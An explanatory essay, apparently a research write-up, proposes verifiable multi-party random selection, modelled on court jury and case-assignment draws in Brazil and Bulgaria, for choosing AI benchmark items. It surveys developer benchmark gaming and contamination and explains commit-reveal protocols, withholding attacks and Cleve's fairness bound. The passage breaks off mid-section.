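# Drawing AI test questions the way jurors can be drawn: verifiable random selection by several parties

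## Why should a developer not choose its own test questions?

Verifiable random selection means drawing a name, number or question at random in a way that outsiders can check afterwards. Cryptographers have designed such procedures for juries. Several people who distrust one another draw a juror or judge together, and the draw should be fair if at least one of them is honest. AI tests have a similar need because developers, the companies and laboratories that build the models, publish many of the scores themselves. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that developers promote new models with coding scores and that other companies use the same scores to decide which tools to buy. Developers therefore have good reason to want favourable questions.

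### Items, banks and samples

An item is one question or task in an AI test, together with the rule for scoring the answer. For example, FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. For each problem, the model submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point or none. An item bank is the full, fixed list of items from which a tester can draw. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the FrontierMath bank has held 338 problems since June 2026, and twelve of them are public.

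A held-out item is one that the tester keeps from developers so that nobody can train a model on it. Safety testers want the same secrecy. Their items are often red-team prompts, which are inputs meant to make a model do something harmful or forbidden, and the score is the share of prompts that succeed. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two private collections of this sort, one from the industry consortium MLCommons and one from Singapore's AI safety institute. The Singapore collection tests for content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

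A tester may not want to use the whole bank. FrontierMath allows a model up to a million tokens (word fragments) of work on each problem, which costs money, and every item that a model reads on its developer's computers is an item that the developer can read too. So the tester draws a sample and lets the score on the sample stand for the score on the bank. Suppose the bank has N items, the model would solve a share p of them, and the tester draws n items in such a way that every set of n has the same chance. The share solved in the sample then equals p on average, with a typical error of

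√( p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ).

If a model would solve exactly half of a bank of 338 items, its score on a random sample of 50 would have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Nineteen samples in twenty would give a score between roughly 37 and 63 per cent.

All of this depends on every item having an equal chance of selection. The same model solves 169 of the 338 items, so anyone who knows which ones can assemble a sample of 50 genuine items that gives it any score from 0 to 100 per cent. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe two models that each solve half of all tasks. If the test contains only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first scores 100 per cent and the second scores zero, although they are equally good overall. Selection can distort results in this way even if nobody intends it. Wohnig and colleagues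 criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, because its organisers kept only questions that five particular models had failed. In their view, this penalises those five models and favours new ones.

### Four ways to choose after the fact

A developer that picks the test questions can raise its model's score without improving the model. It can do the same by testing many versions of the model and reporting the best one, running many tests and publishing the flattering results, or training the model on questions the developer has already seen.

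A random draw that the developer cannot influence prevents it from picking the test items. The draw does not solve the other problems by itself, but other rules can build on it. If the developer has to fix the model version before the draw, it cannot swap in a version that happens to suit the items drawn. If each draw leaves a public record, readers can see when a result is missing. Training is harder to deal with. A draw that comes after the model is fixed prevents the developer from training on the drawn items in particular, but a developer that has seen the whole question bank has already seen every item that could be drawn.

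The public evidence on developers picking their own test questions is mostly argument and example. There is much more evidence on the other practices, some of it from the developers themselves.

### Choosing the version

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by human votes. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the site using data on two million contests, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that some developers could enter several unreleased versions of a model under aliases, watch the ratings, and make only the best version public. In the first three months of 2025, academic laboratories had none of these private variants. Google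 had ten in the main arena, and Meta had 27, or 43 counting the separate leaderboard for images.

This sort of testing tends to raise a developer's rating even when all the versions are equally good. Each rating rests on a limited number of votes, so it depends partly on luck, and the highest of several ratings will on average be higher than any single one. Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different late versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

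How much a developer gains from many variants is less clear. In one place, the paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and in another, about 50 points from twenty. Most of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the rules on testing before release had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. It also said the simulated gains came from a bell curve whose width the authors had picked arbitrarily. LMArena estimated the benefit at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in after release. It attributed the difference between the two identical copies to ordinary noise because their margins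 of error overlapped.

The last objection fails because a developer that may keep the better of two entries always benefits from noise. The difference between the copies was indeed noise, and Singh and colleagues chose identical copies for that reason. The argument about new votes is much stronger. On a site where strangers keep voting after release, the effect of early luck fades, and LMArena has promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive if the developer tested more than ten variants in parallel. With a fixed set of items, no later votes correct the score.

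LMArena also defended private testing as a good way for developers to find their best model. That is fair as long as the public gets the model that earned the rating. In April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced a new family of models and advertised a rating of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it in second place. The announcement attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version", but the version that people could download was a different one. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to please human voters, and a Meta spokesperson replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". LMArena then added the version that Meta had released. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduced a user's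 post that put it in 32nd place.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied a rumour at the time that the company had also trained Llama 4 on test items. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him from the interview as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun was hardly a neutral witness, since The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that he was leaving to start his own company and described Meta's AI operation in grim terms. But his account fits what Meta had admitted in passing in its own announcement. It does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because LeCun spoke of switching models and not of training on the tests.

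A random draw of questions would not have prevented any of this, because the developer could still have used a different version of Llama 4 for each benchmark. The missing safeguard was a frozen model, a single version that the developer publicly commits to before testing starts and uses for every test.

### Choosing what to publish

Results for the private variants on Chatbot Arena were also published selectively, since the ratings of the losing versions never appeared. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score, with no option to withdraw it, and suggest a limit of about three variants in testing at once.

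In other cases the choice is harder to see, because a developer can vary the conditions of a test as well as the model. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, looked at a week in September 2026 when four large developers released models. On the published figures alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 beat OpenAI's GPT-6 at coding tasks that a model carries out on its own. Marie doubted the comparison because developers publish very little about the prompts, tools and sampling method behind such figures. An outsider cannot tell from such a figure whether the developer tried one setup or thirty.

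### Training on the items

FrontierMath shows how a developer can hold the questions of a test that other people believe is independent. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 but disclosed OpenAI's involvement only around the announcement of o3, an OpenAI model that set a record on the test. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying.

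The safeguard against OpenAI training on those problems was a promise, which Epoch AI described as a "verbal agreement" in a reply on the web page of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the same reply, Epoch AI also mentioned a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen. But according to the later statement, Epoch AI was still finalising that set, which would have 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions. This protects the test less than keeping the problems secret would, because a company with OpenAI's means could have them solved or train on similar ones.

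There is no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout. With this kind of access, even an honest developer cannot show that it was honest. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the bank in the June 2026 version, and drawing items at random from that part would not make its scores any easier to trust.

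Training on a test can raise a model's score without giving it the skill the test is meant to measure. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small language models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, from scratch on ordinary text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At around a hundred copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. But the models had memorized the solutions, so when the researchers reworded the problems and kept the numbers, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the scores fell back to the level of the uncontaminated models, which is practically zero for models of this size.

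A hundred copies of the MATH test make up a large share of the training text in this experiment, about a fifth for the smallest model and 2 per cent for the largest, because the test runs to about 1.4 million tokens and the models trained on only 20 tokens for each parameter. Meta trained Llama 4 on more than 30 trillion tokens, and a test that slips into that much text by accident will be a tiny fraction of it. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more training on fresh text weakens the effect. But the larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and in almost all of the models, even a single copy pushed the prediction error on the test below the lowest level that the researchers estimated clean training could ever reach. A developer that trained on a test deliberately could also include as many copies as it wanted. The experiment shows that a near-perfect score can come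 from memory alone, though it does not settle how much contamination inflates the scores of today's largest models.

Training on items that resemble the test can also raise a model's score. Singh and colleagues trained a model with a growing share of data from Chatbot Arena, from none to 70 per cent, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test in the style of the Arena, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has 500 items and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the gain may not carry over to the Arena. That objection is reasonable, but the finding is still a concern for anyone with a fixed item bank, which is much more like ArenaHard than like the Arena.

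Leakage is also common in practice. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and others that found strong signs of it in roughly half of 31 models. In February 2026 OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a coding test it had released in August 2024. Ganhotra treats the retirement as the most visible instance of a wider problem with contaminated training data and wrong answer keys. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail, including checks for leakage and a second score on any cleaner subset of the items.

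### Why one drawer is not enough

Suppose that the bank is secret, the developer has frozen the model, and everyone agrees that 50 items should be drawn from the bank at random. Somebody still has to draw them. A court official who draws jurors' names from a list may have a friend on trial or have taken a bribe. Likewise, a developer, or an evaluator whom the developer pays, may benefit from an easy set of items. Even an honest drawer cannot prove that it did not cheat, because a list from a fair draw looks like any other list. Nobody can see whether the official drew once or drew twenty times and kept the names he liked. With the 338-item bank above, the best of twenty secret draws would give the model that solves half the items a score of about 62 per cent on average. The jury-draw protocol addresses this by having several parties each contribute a secret random number, so that no single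 party controls the outcome.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

The protocol needs a way to commit to a number without revealing it, and a way to prove who committed to it. Both start from the hash, a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from any piece of data. Under SHA-256, a widely used formula, the word "hello" has a 64-character fingerprint that begins 2cf24dba. The fingerprint of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, and the rest is just as different. Anyone with the data can compute its hash instantly. Nobody knows a practical way to recover hard-to-guess data from its hash, or to find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

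A commitment is a published hash that fixes a value without revealing it. Suppose Anna has to choose a number from 0 to 9 before Ben chooses his. If she tells him her number, he can choose his in response, but if she keeps it secret, she can change it after hearing his. So she picks 7, adds a long random string called a salt after it, and publishes the hash of the whole. Without the salt, Ben could hash all ten digits and see which one matched. After Ben names his number, Anna reveals the 7 and the salt, and he checks that they produce the published hash. She cannot claim that she picked 3, because she would need a string that starts with 3 and has the same hash.

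Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, apply this to AI models that grade other models' answers. In their pilot with 58 questions, some graders changed their scores when they were shown which model had written an answer. Their scheme requires the grader to publish a hash of its score and a salt before it sees the model's name. A developer can freeze a model in a similar way, by publishing a hash of its file.

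A hash does not show who published it, so Anna also needs a digital signature. She has two matching keys, which are very large numbers. She keeps the private key secret and gives everyone the public key. Her computer uses the private key and a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. Once Anna has signed her commitment, she cannot disown it, and Ben cannot publish a different one in her name. Trask and colleagues also use signatures when they run a private test on a secret model. The chip that does the computing signs a hash of the software loaded on it, so the developer and the evaluator can both check which program will handle their data. If a private key leaks, whoever has it can sign as Anna or as the chip, so the assurance lasts only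 while the keys stay secret.

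## How can several parties draw a juror so that none controls the result?

Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern (2018), in *Assessing randomness in case assignment*, trace the use of lots in courts back to ancient Athens, which drew an ordinary court of 501 citizens from a body of 6,000. Jurors and judges come to court with opinions, so a litigant who could choose them could largely determine the verdict. Drawing lots makes the choice of who decides the case independent of what the litigants want. Doctors assign patients to treatments at random for a similar reason. If patients chose for themselves, the rich and well informed would be concentrated in the treatment they preferred, and since they tend to recover more often anyway, nobody could tell how much the treatment had helped.

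A lottery can be biased even when it is held in public. *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science* (Stern, Simplicio and colleagues, 2020) describes the American draft lottery for the Vietnam war, in which officials put balls marked with birthdays into a transparent urn. The balls for the end of the year went in last, and later analysis found that the draw had favoured them. When Brazil and Bulgaria began assigning court cases by computer, the public could no longer even watch the draw.

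### Brazil's hidden draw

Every case at Brazil's Supreme Court has a rapporteur, the justice who manages it. An electronic system draws the rapporteur from the eleven justices, leaving out the court's president and anyone else who is unavailable. Under the court's rules, this system is public. But when the journalist Belisário (2018) requested the algorithm under Brazil's access-to-information law, the court did not answer within the legal deadlines. It had already turned down a citizen's request in 2016.

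Belisário therefore looked at the results, and found that 589,455 assignments from 2007 to 2017 were spread fairly evenly. An even spread is weak evidence of a random draw, because a clerk would also produce one by dealing out the cases in strict rotation, or by steering a single important case and drawing all the others honestly.

Marcondes and colleagues analysed 625,498 assignments in 14 classes of case more carefully. They estimated each justice's chance of receiving the next case, allowing for vacant seats and for how many cases of that class each seat had already received. In 13 of the 14 classes the chances differed by more than luck could explain, though in most of them the differences were too small to matter in practice. The researchers did not conclude that the draw was biased, because some cases skip the draw and go straight to a justice who already has a related case, and the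 data did not mark which ones. Belisário put these at 8 per cent of the total, which in this dataset would be about 50,000 cases, easily enough to make a fair draw look uneven.

Better data would not settle the matter either, because statistics on past assignments cannot show whether any particular case had a fair draw. Abeni and Lins (2020), in *Sistema de sorteio justo, rastreável e auditável para aplicações legais*, quote a 2018 University of Brasília study in which experts with a closer view of the system saw no objection to publishing its source code but could not vouch for its reliability.

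The court still uses an electronic draw. The newspaper reporter Peixoto (2026) explains in *Saiba como é feito sorteio no STF que define o relator* that justices with a large backlog are less likely to get a new case. In September 2026 the system drew Alexandre de Moraes for a case involving his wife. He recused himself, and a second draw picked Luiz Fux, Maia (2026) reported in *Fux é sorteado relator em ação sobre entrada de esposa de Moraes*. The first result is no sign of manipulation, since the system does not check for personal ties. The court also logs each assignment so the public can follow where a case went, but the log does not prove that the draws were random.

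A random draw also doesn't help when people find a way around it. In October 2026 the court's president made a rule to stop people from choosing a rapporteur, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Fachin atende a pedido de Kassio e cria regra para evitar escolha* (2026). The president's office must now approve new requests from people who are not parties to a case before those requests reach a justice.

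### Bulgaria's repeatable draw

Publishing the software would be an improvement, but somebody would still have to run it. *Distributed Random Number Generation for the Needs of Public Governance* (Lalev, 2018) describes how court officials in Bulgaria could manipulate a draw they ran themselves. Since 2007, Bulgarian law has required courts to assign cases to judges at random by electronic means, because the public feared that court presidents were choosing loyal judges. Most courts used a program called LawChoice. An investigation at the end of 2014 found that the program kept its records in ordinary files on the court's own computer. An official could copy the files before a draw and, if he disliked the judge selected, restore them and draw again, leaving no trace of the first draw.

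In a court with ten eligible judges, an official who wanted a particular one would need ten draws on average, and would succeed within twenty draws 88 per cent of the time. Stern and colleagues call this cheat rerandomization. Secretly drawing twenty samples of test items and keeping the best is the same cheat.

The Bulgarian authorities responded by centralising the system and making the files harder to delete. Lalev considered this inadequate because the program and its data would still be on one computer, and whoever administered that computer could manipulate it. Publishing the code doesn't solve this problem, since outsiders could read every line and still not know whether the court ran that version, or how many times.

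### The draw, step by step

*A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (Silva, Simplicio and colleagues, 2020) replaces the single computer's draw with a commit-reveal protocol, in which the parties first publish commitments to their secret numbers and only then reveal the numbers.

Before they start, the parties agree on a description of the draw, called Draw. It begins with a unique identifier, such as the case number followed by a counter. The two draws in the Moraes case, number 41.091, could have been labelled 41.091#0 and 41.091#1, and anyone who saw the second label would know to ask about the first draw. The description then lists the drawing parties, whom Silva and colleagues call stakeholders, each with a public key for checking signatures. In a trial, the parties might be the prosecutor, the defence lawyer and the judge, along with an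 outside body such as the bar council.

The description also contains E, the list of candidates. The list needs an unambiguous order, such as by identity number, because the draw produces a position in the list rather than a name. People with a conflict of interest should already be off the list, since the draw cannot correct a wrong list. The parties may also add a readable note about the case.

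Each party then does the following, where |E| stands for the number of entries in the list:

1. It picks two random numbers and keeps them secret. The mask is at least 128 bits long, or up to 39 digits. The share is a whole number from 0 to |E| − 1.
2. It computes a commitment, C = H(Draw, mask, share), where H is a hash function such as SHA-256.
3. It signs the description and the commitment together and sends them to all the others.
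4. It waits until it has everyone else's commitment and has checked every signature. Only then does it reveal its mask and share.
5. It checks that everyone else's mask and share produce the commitment they sent earlier, and computes the result, d = (sum of all shares) mod |E|.

"Mod" means the remainder after division, so 12 mod 5 is 2. The draw selects the candidate at position d, counting from 0.

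The mask serves the same purpose as the salt in Anna's commitment. The hash includes the description, so nobody can reuse a commitment from an earlier draw. The parties don't need to sign their reveals, because each party's signed commitment already fixes what it can reveal.

The wait in step 4 matters most. In an example from Stern and colleagues, a draw has twelve positions and the other parties' numbers add up to 3. A party that knew this and wanted position 5 could contribute a 2. The commitments prevent this because every party has to fix its number while the others are still secret.

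### Why one honest share is enough

The protocol's central claim, the one-honest-party guarantee, is that every candidate has the same chance of being drawn if at least one party picks its share at random and keeps it secret until the reveal. To prove this, let m be the number of entries in the list, X the honest party's share, and Y the sum of the other shares, mod m. X takes each value from 0 to m − 1 with probability 1/m and is independent of Y.

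Take any position z. If the others' shares add up to y, then exactly one value of X brings the total to z, namely (z − y) mod m, and X has that value with probability 1/m. Adding up over every possible y gives

P(d = z) = Σ P(Y = y) × P(X = (z − y) mod m) = Σ P(Y = y) × 1/m = 1/m.

The last step works because the probabilities of all the possible values of Y add up to 1. The proof assumes nothing about how the others chose their shares, so they may all have picked zero or agreed on their numbers beforehand. Stern and colleagues compare the honest share to a hard spin of a roulette wheel, after which it no longer matters where the wheel started.

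The proof requires the honest share to be uniformly random, which rules out a number somebody just thought of. Stern and colleagues suggest rolling ten-sided dice, one roll for each digit. The range must also be exactly right. If a party drawing from five candidates picked at random from 0 to 5, both 0 and 5 would select the same person, whose chance would be one in three instead of one in five.

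Independence is harder to secure, and the commitments provide it only if no party can copy another's commitment and pass it off as its own. The proof also assumes that every party completes the reveal, but a party may refuse if it dislikes the total that is emerging. If all the parties collude, they can choose the winner without leaving any sign of it in the record. Silva and colleagues think such collusion is easy to avoid in a trial, because the prosecution and the defence want opposite outcomes.

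### Four parties and five candidates

Suppose a prosecutor, a defence lawyer, a judge and the bar council have to draw one juror from five candidates. The candidates, in order of identity number, are Alves (0), Braga (1), Costa (2), Dias (3) and Esteves (4). All four parties send their signed commitments and then reveal their shares, which are 3 for the prosecutor, 4 for the defence, 1 for the judge and 4 for the bar council. The shares total 12, and 12 mod 5 is 2, so Costa is the juror.

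Now suppose that the defence lawyer was the only honest party and that the other three had agreed on their numbers in advance. Their shares add up to 8. They had to commit to them without knowing the defence's share, which could have been any of five numbers:

| Defence's share | Total | Total mod 5 | Juror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | Dias |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | Esteves |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | Alves |
| 3 | 11 | 1 | Braga |
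| 4 | 12 | 2 | Costa |

Each candidate appears once in the last column, so each had one chance in five. If the three had agreed on different numbers, the names would only have moved up or down.

A journalist who was not there can check the draw from the public record, which consists of the description, the four public keys, the four signed commitments, and the four masks and shares. She verifies each signature, hashes the description with each party's mask and share, and compares the four hashes with the commitments. Then she adds the shares, divides by five, and looks up the remainder in the list. If the prosecutor had wanted Alves and had changed his 3 to a 1 after seeing the other shares, his hash would no longer match his commitment.

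She does not have to inspect anybody's software or hardware, but she should ask the parties themselves which commitments they received. If the messages went through a server, its operator could work with a dishonest party to show her a different set. Two different commitments signed by the same party for the same draw would prove that the party had cheated.

The Bulgarian trick fails here too. An official could restore the old files on his own computer, but the other parties would still have copies of his signed commitment.

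### Many draws at once

Brazil's Supreme Court receives 328 new cases a day on average, according to Peixoto. If each one needed its own draw, every party would have to sign and send 328 commitments a day. Silva and colleagues cut this to one by chaining the commitments together. A party picks one mask, and a separate share for each draw. It computes the first commitment as usual and then uses each commitment as the mask for the next:

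C₀ = H(Draw₀, mask, share₀)
C₁ = H(Draw₁, C₀, share₁)
C₂ = H(Draw₂, C₁, share₂)

and so on. The party signs and sends only the last commitment in the chain. In the reveal it publishes the first mask and all the shares, and anyone can rebuild the chain from these. If the party changed even one share, the hash for that draw would change, and so would every hash after it, including the one that it signed.

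The chain suits a court that has to pick one judge for each of many cases. A jury of twelve needs an extra rule, because separate draws from the same list can pick the same person more than once. With a hundred candidates and twelve draws, the chance of at least one repeat is about half. The parties can avoid repeats by agreeing to take each chosen person off the list before the next draw. The shares then run from 0 to 99 in the first draw, 0 to 98 in the second, and so on.

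### Unequal chances

Some courts do not want every candidate to have the same chance. The Brazilian court favours justices with fewer cases, and another court might favour specialists. Silva and colleagues handle this by entering a candidate in the list more than once. Suppose four judges should have chances of 1/6, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/3. The smallest number that 6, 4 and 3 all divide is 12, so the list needs twelve entries:

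| Judge | Chance | Entries | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 2 | 0–1 |
| B | 1/4 | 3 | 2–4 |
| C | 1/4 | 3 | 5–7 |
| D | 1/3 | 4 | 8–11 |

The parties now pick shares from 0 to 11. If they reveal 7, 11, 2 and 5, the total is 25, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12, so judge A gets the case. The proof still applies because each of the twelve positions is equally likely. A list of 100 entries is enough for chances given as percentages. The computer only has to store each name with its chance, not all the repeats.

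This makes the weights public. In Brazil they were a large part of what the court kept secret. The court had confirmed that a justice's existing caseload affected the odds, but had not said by how much. Belisário raises an argument for keeping the weights secret: someone who knows the formula and the past assignments can forecast which justices are likely to get a case. A litigant might then wait to file until the odds suited him.

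But secrecy does not take this advantage away from insiders. When the justice in charge of the Lava Jato corruption cases died, the press reported that court staff expected Edson Fachin to succeed him, and the system did draw Fachin. Published weights would at least give everyone the same information. They would also limit how useful a forecast is, since even the most favoured judge in the table above is passed over in two draws out of three.

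### Doing without the shares

Silva and colleagues also consider a shorter version in which the parties reveal only their masks and add those up instead. This saves a little data, but it makes some candidates very slightly more likely than others, because the number of possible masks is usually not a multiple of the number of candidates.

For example, a mask of three bits can be any number from 0 to 7. Divided by five, these eight numbers leave remainders of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 1 and 2. Three of the remainders come up twice and the other two only once, so three candidates have a chance of 2/8 and two have a chance of 1/8. With a mask of 128 bits, the gap between the highest and lowest chances shrinks to one in 2¹²⁸, which would matter only if the list were enormously long. Silva and colleagues recommend keeping the shares anyway, because lists with unequal chances can grow.

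In the shorter version, the parties can make several draws from a single reveal. They should feed the full sum of the masks into a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns one starting number into a long sequence of random-looking ones. If they used only the remainder after dividing the sum by five, the generator could produce just five sequences, and anyone could work them all out in advance.

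### From a telephone call to a courtroom

The idea goes back to the computer scientist Manuel Blum, who asked in the early 1980s how two people who distrust each other could flip a coin over the telephone. If Anna flips the coin and tells Ben the result, he has to take her word for it. They can avoid this by using a commitment. Anna commits to 0 or 1, Ben says 0 or 1, and Anna then reveals her number. The result is heads if the sum of their numbers is even and tails if it is odd.

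Abeni and Lins liken the draw to *Dedos Iguais* ("equal fingers"), a game that Brazilian children use to decide who goes first. The game is the jury draw with two parties and two candidates. Online casinos and card games used similar methods long before anyone proposed them for courts.

Lalev had adapted Blum's idea for the Bulgarian courts two years before the Brazilian proposal, and combined the secrets differently. One party, the initiator, commits to a number from 0 to k − 1, where k is the length of the list. Each of the others, the guarantors, commits to a permutation, a table that sends each position in the list to a position, with no two going to the same one. After the parties reveal their secrets, everyone runs the initiator's number through the tables in turn. If the number is 2 and the first guarantor's table sends 2 to 4, the second guarantor's table is applied to 4, and so on.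 Every position is equally likely to be drawn if the number or any one of the tables is truly random.

Adding a share, as in the Brazilian protocol, is equivalent to using a table that shifts every position by the same amount. It gives the same guarantee with much less data. For a list of a thousand names, each of Lalev's guarantors must send a thousand numbers, while a party in the Brazilian draw sends one share and one mask.

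Lalev considered the daily running of such a system in more detail. He suggested that bodies such as the Ministry of Justice, the ombudsman, the presidency and EU institutions act as guarantors. Each would keep its own register of draws and refuse to take part if a new draw's number was out of sequence. He thought three to five participants was about the limit, because it can be hard to tell who is to blame when a draw breaks down, and inspectors would have to visit every participant's data centre. He assumed that an outside authority could force everyone to finish a draw, which is more realistic in a court system than among strangers on the internet.

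These methods had not got beyond prototypes when the researchers published their work. Silva and colleagues released a Java library that anyone may use and adapt, and Stern and colleagues added a simple test interface. In their demonstration, five parties draw a number below ten million. The parties' shares add up to 26,932,980, and the winning number is the remainder after dividing by ten million, 6,932,980. Abeni and Lins, two students at the University of São Paulo, built a working demonstration app and a second software package in 2020.

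None of the researchers reports that a court has adopted such a draw. Stern and colleagues hoped Brazilian courts would soon use their tool and offered to help. Lalev thought Bulgaria was unlikely to try his. He also doubted that it would win over the public even if it worked, because most people know nothing about cryptography and might trust his tool no more than the old software.

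## What can a party do when it dislikes the result?

The one-honest-party guarantee fails if a party refuses to reveal its share or copies another party's commitment. A dishonest party can do either without breaking the hash function or forging a signature.

### The last party to reveal

The parties in the jury draw don't have to reveal their shares at the same time. In the example with five candidates, suppose that the prosecutor, the defence lawyer and the judge have revealed 3, 4 and 1, and the bar council has not yet revealed its share. The bar council knows that its share is 4, so it knows before anyone else that the total is 12 and that Costa will be the juror. It can no longer change the 4, but it can prevent the draw from producing a result by staying silent, which is called withholding, or the last-revealer attack.

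Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol cannot prevent a party from refusing to reveal its contribution. Everyone can see who failed to reveal, so a court can punish that party. They suggest that the others could start again without it if its participation is not mandatory.

The new draw is fair in itself, but it gives the bar council a second chance, because it would have kept the first result if it had liked it. If the bar council wants Alves, the option of a restart raises Alves's chance from 20 per cent to 36 per cent (1/5 + 4/5 × 1/5). If it only wants to keep Costa off the jury, it can cut Costa's chance from 20 per cent to 4 per cent. An accomplice among the remaining parties can then withhold in the second draw too. Three colluding parties out of four get up to four draws, the last run by the one honest party alone, and their favourite candidate wins 59 per cent of the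 time.

The parties could instead finish the first draw without the missing share. The other three shares add up to 8, which leaves a remainder of 3, so Dias would be the juror. This rule is worse than a restart, because the bar council can work out both results before it decides whether to reveal its share, and so can choose between Costa and Dias. Unless its share is zero, the two results are different people, so it can always keep any one candidate off the jury, and it gets its favourite 40 per cent of the time. Three colluding parties who reveal last can each reveal or withhold, so together they have up to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 results to choose from.

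### Cleve's theorem

A better protocol can shrink this advantage but not remove it. Cleve proved this in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986) for any protocol in which at least half the parties may be dishonest and the honest ones must get a result whatever the others do. In the simplest case, Anna and Ben toss a coin by exchanging messages for r rounds, each sending one message per round. If they always agree on the result when both are honest, one of them can shift the other's chance of heads away from one half by at least 1/(8r + 2) by stopping early.

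To see why, suppose that at every point in the protocol Anna and Ben each have a fallback, which is the result they would announce if the other went silent. Before any messages, their fallbacks are independent, so if both are fair they match half the time. At the end they always match, so some of the messages must together raise the chance of a match from 1/2 to 1.

Take one of those messages, from Anna to Ben. Let a be Anna's fallback just before she sends it, b Ben's fallback before it arrives, and b′ his fallback afterwards. If Anna wants heads, she looks at a. If a is heads, she sends the message and then goes silent, which leaves Ben with b′. If a is tails, she goes silent at once and leaves him with b. She can do the reverse if she wants tails. The chances that these two strategies succeed add up to

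P(a = b′) + P(a ≠ b) = 1 + P(a = b′) − P(a = b).

With a fair coin they would add up to 1, and the excess is the amount by which the message raised the chance of a match. The excesses total 1/2 over all 2r messages, and there are 4r strategies, so at least one strategy gains at least 1/(8r). Cleve's figure is slightly smaller because it also allows for fallbacks that are unfair to begin with.

Adding rounds reduces the bias a party can cause by quitting, but stronger cryptography would not, since the cheat follows the instructions until it stops. In a simple telephone toss where Ben has to flip his own coin if Anna goes silent, Anna can get the side she wants three times in four. If they toss r times and take the majority, one withheld toss matters less, and the bias falls roughly as 1/√r. Moran, Naor and Segev (2016), in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, reduced it to about 1/(4r), close to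 Cleve's limit, by hiding the round in which the protocol settles the result. A party learns nothing about the result before that round, and quitting afterwards does not change it. With 100 rounds the bias is about a quarter of a percentage point. But they left open the problem of making their method efficient enough for practical use.

For more than two parties, Cleve splits them into two halves and treats each half as one party, so the theorem applies to the jury draw as soon as two of the four parties may be colluding. Niitsoo (2008), in *Fairness in two-party random sampling*, extended the bound from a coin to a sample from any distribution, such as a draw of jurors or test items. Buchbinder, Haitner and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Coin Flipping*, improved the best known protocols for more than three parties. They also explain why the parties should not simply toss again when somebody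 quits. If the result is the majority of m coins, a party can look at the first coin, quit if the outcome is unfavourable, and so shift the final result by about 1/√m. A party could bias a restarted jury draw in the same way.

The theorem does not apply when most of the parties are honest, and fully fair protocols exist for that case. It also does not apply when a court can force a lawyer to reveal their contribution, or when a scheme delays the result until it is too late to withhold one.

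### What a second draw is worth in an AI test

An AI developer stands to gain a higher score rather than a particular juror. Suppose a model would solve 70 per cent of a very large item bank and the parties draw 400 items. The score then has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/400), or about 2.3 percentage points. Suppose also that the parties feed the sum of their shares into a pseudo-random number generator, so leaving out one share produces an unrelated sample.

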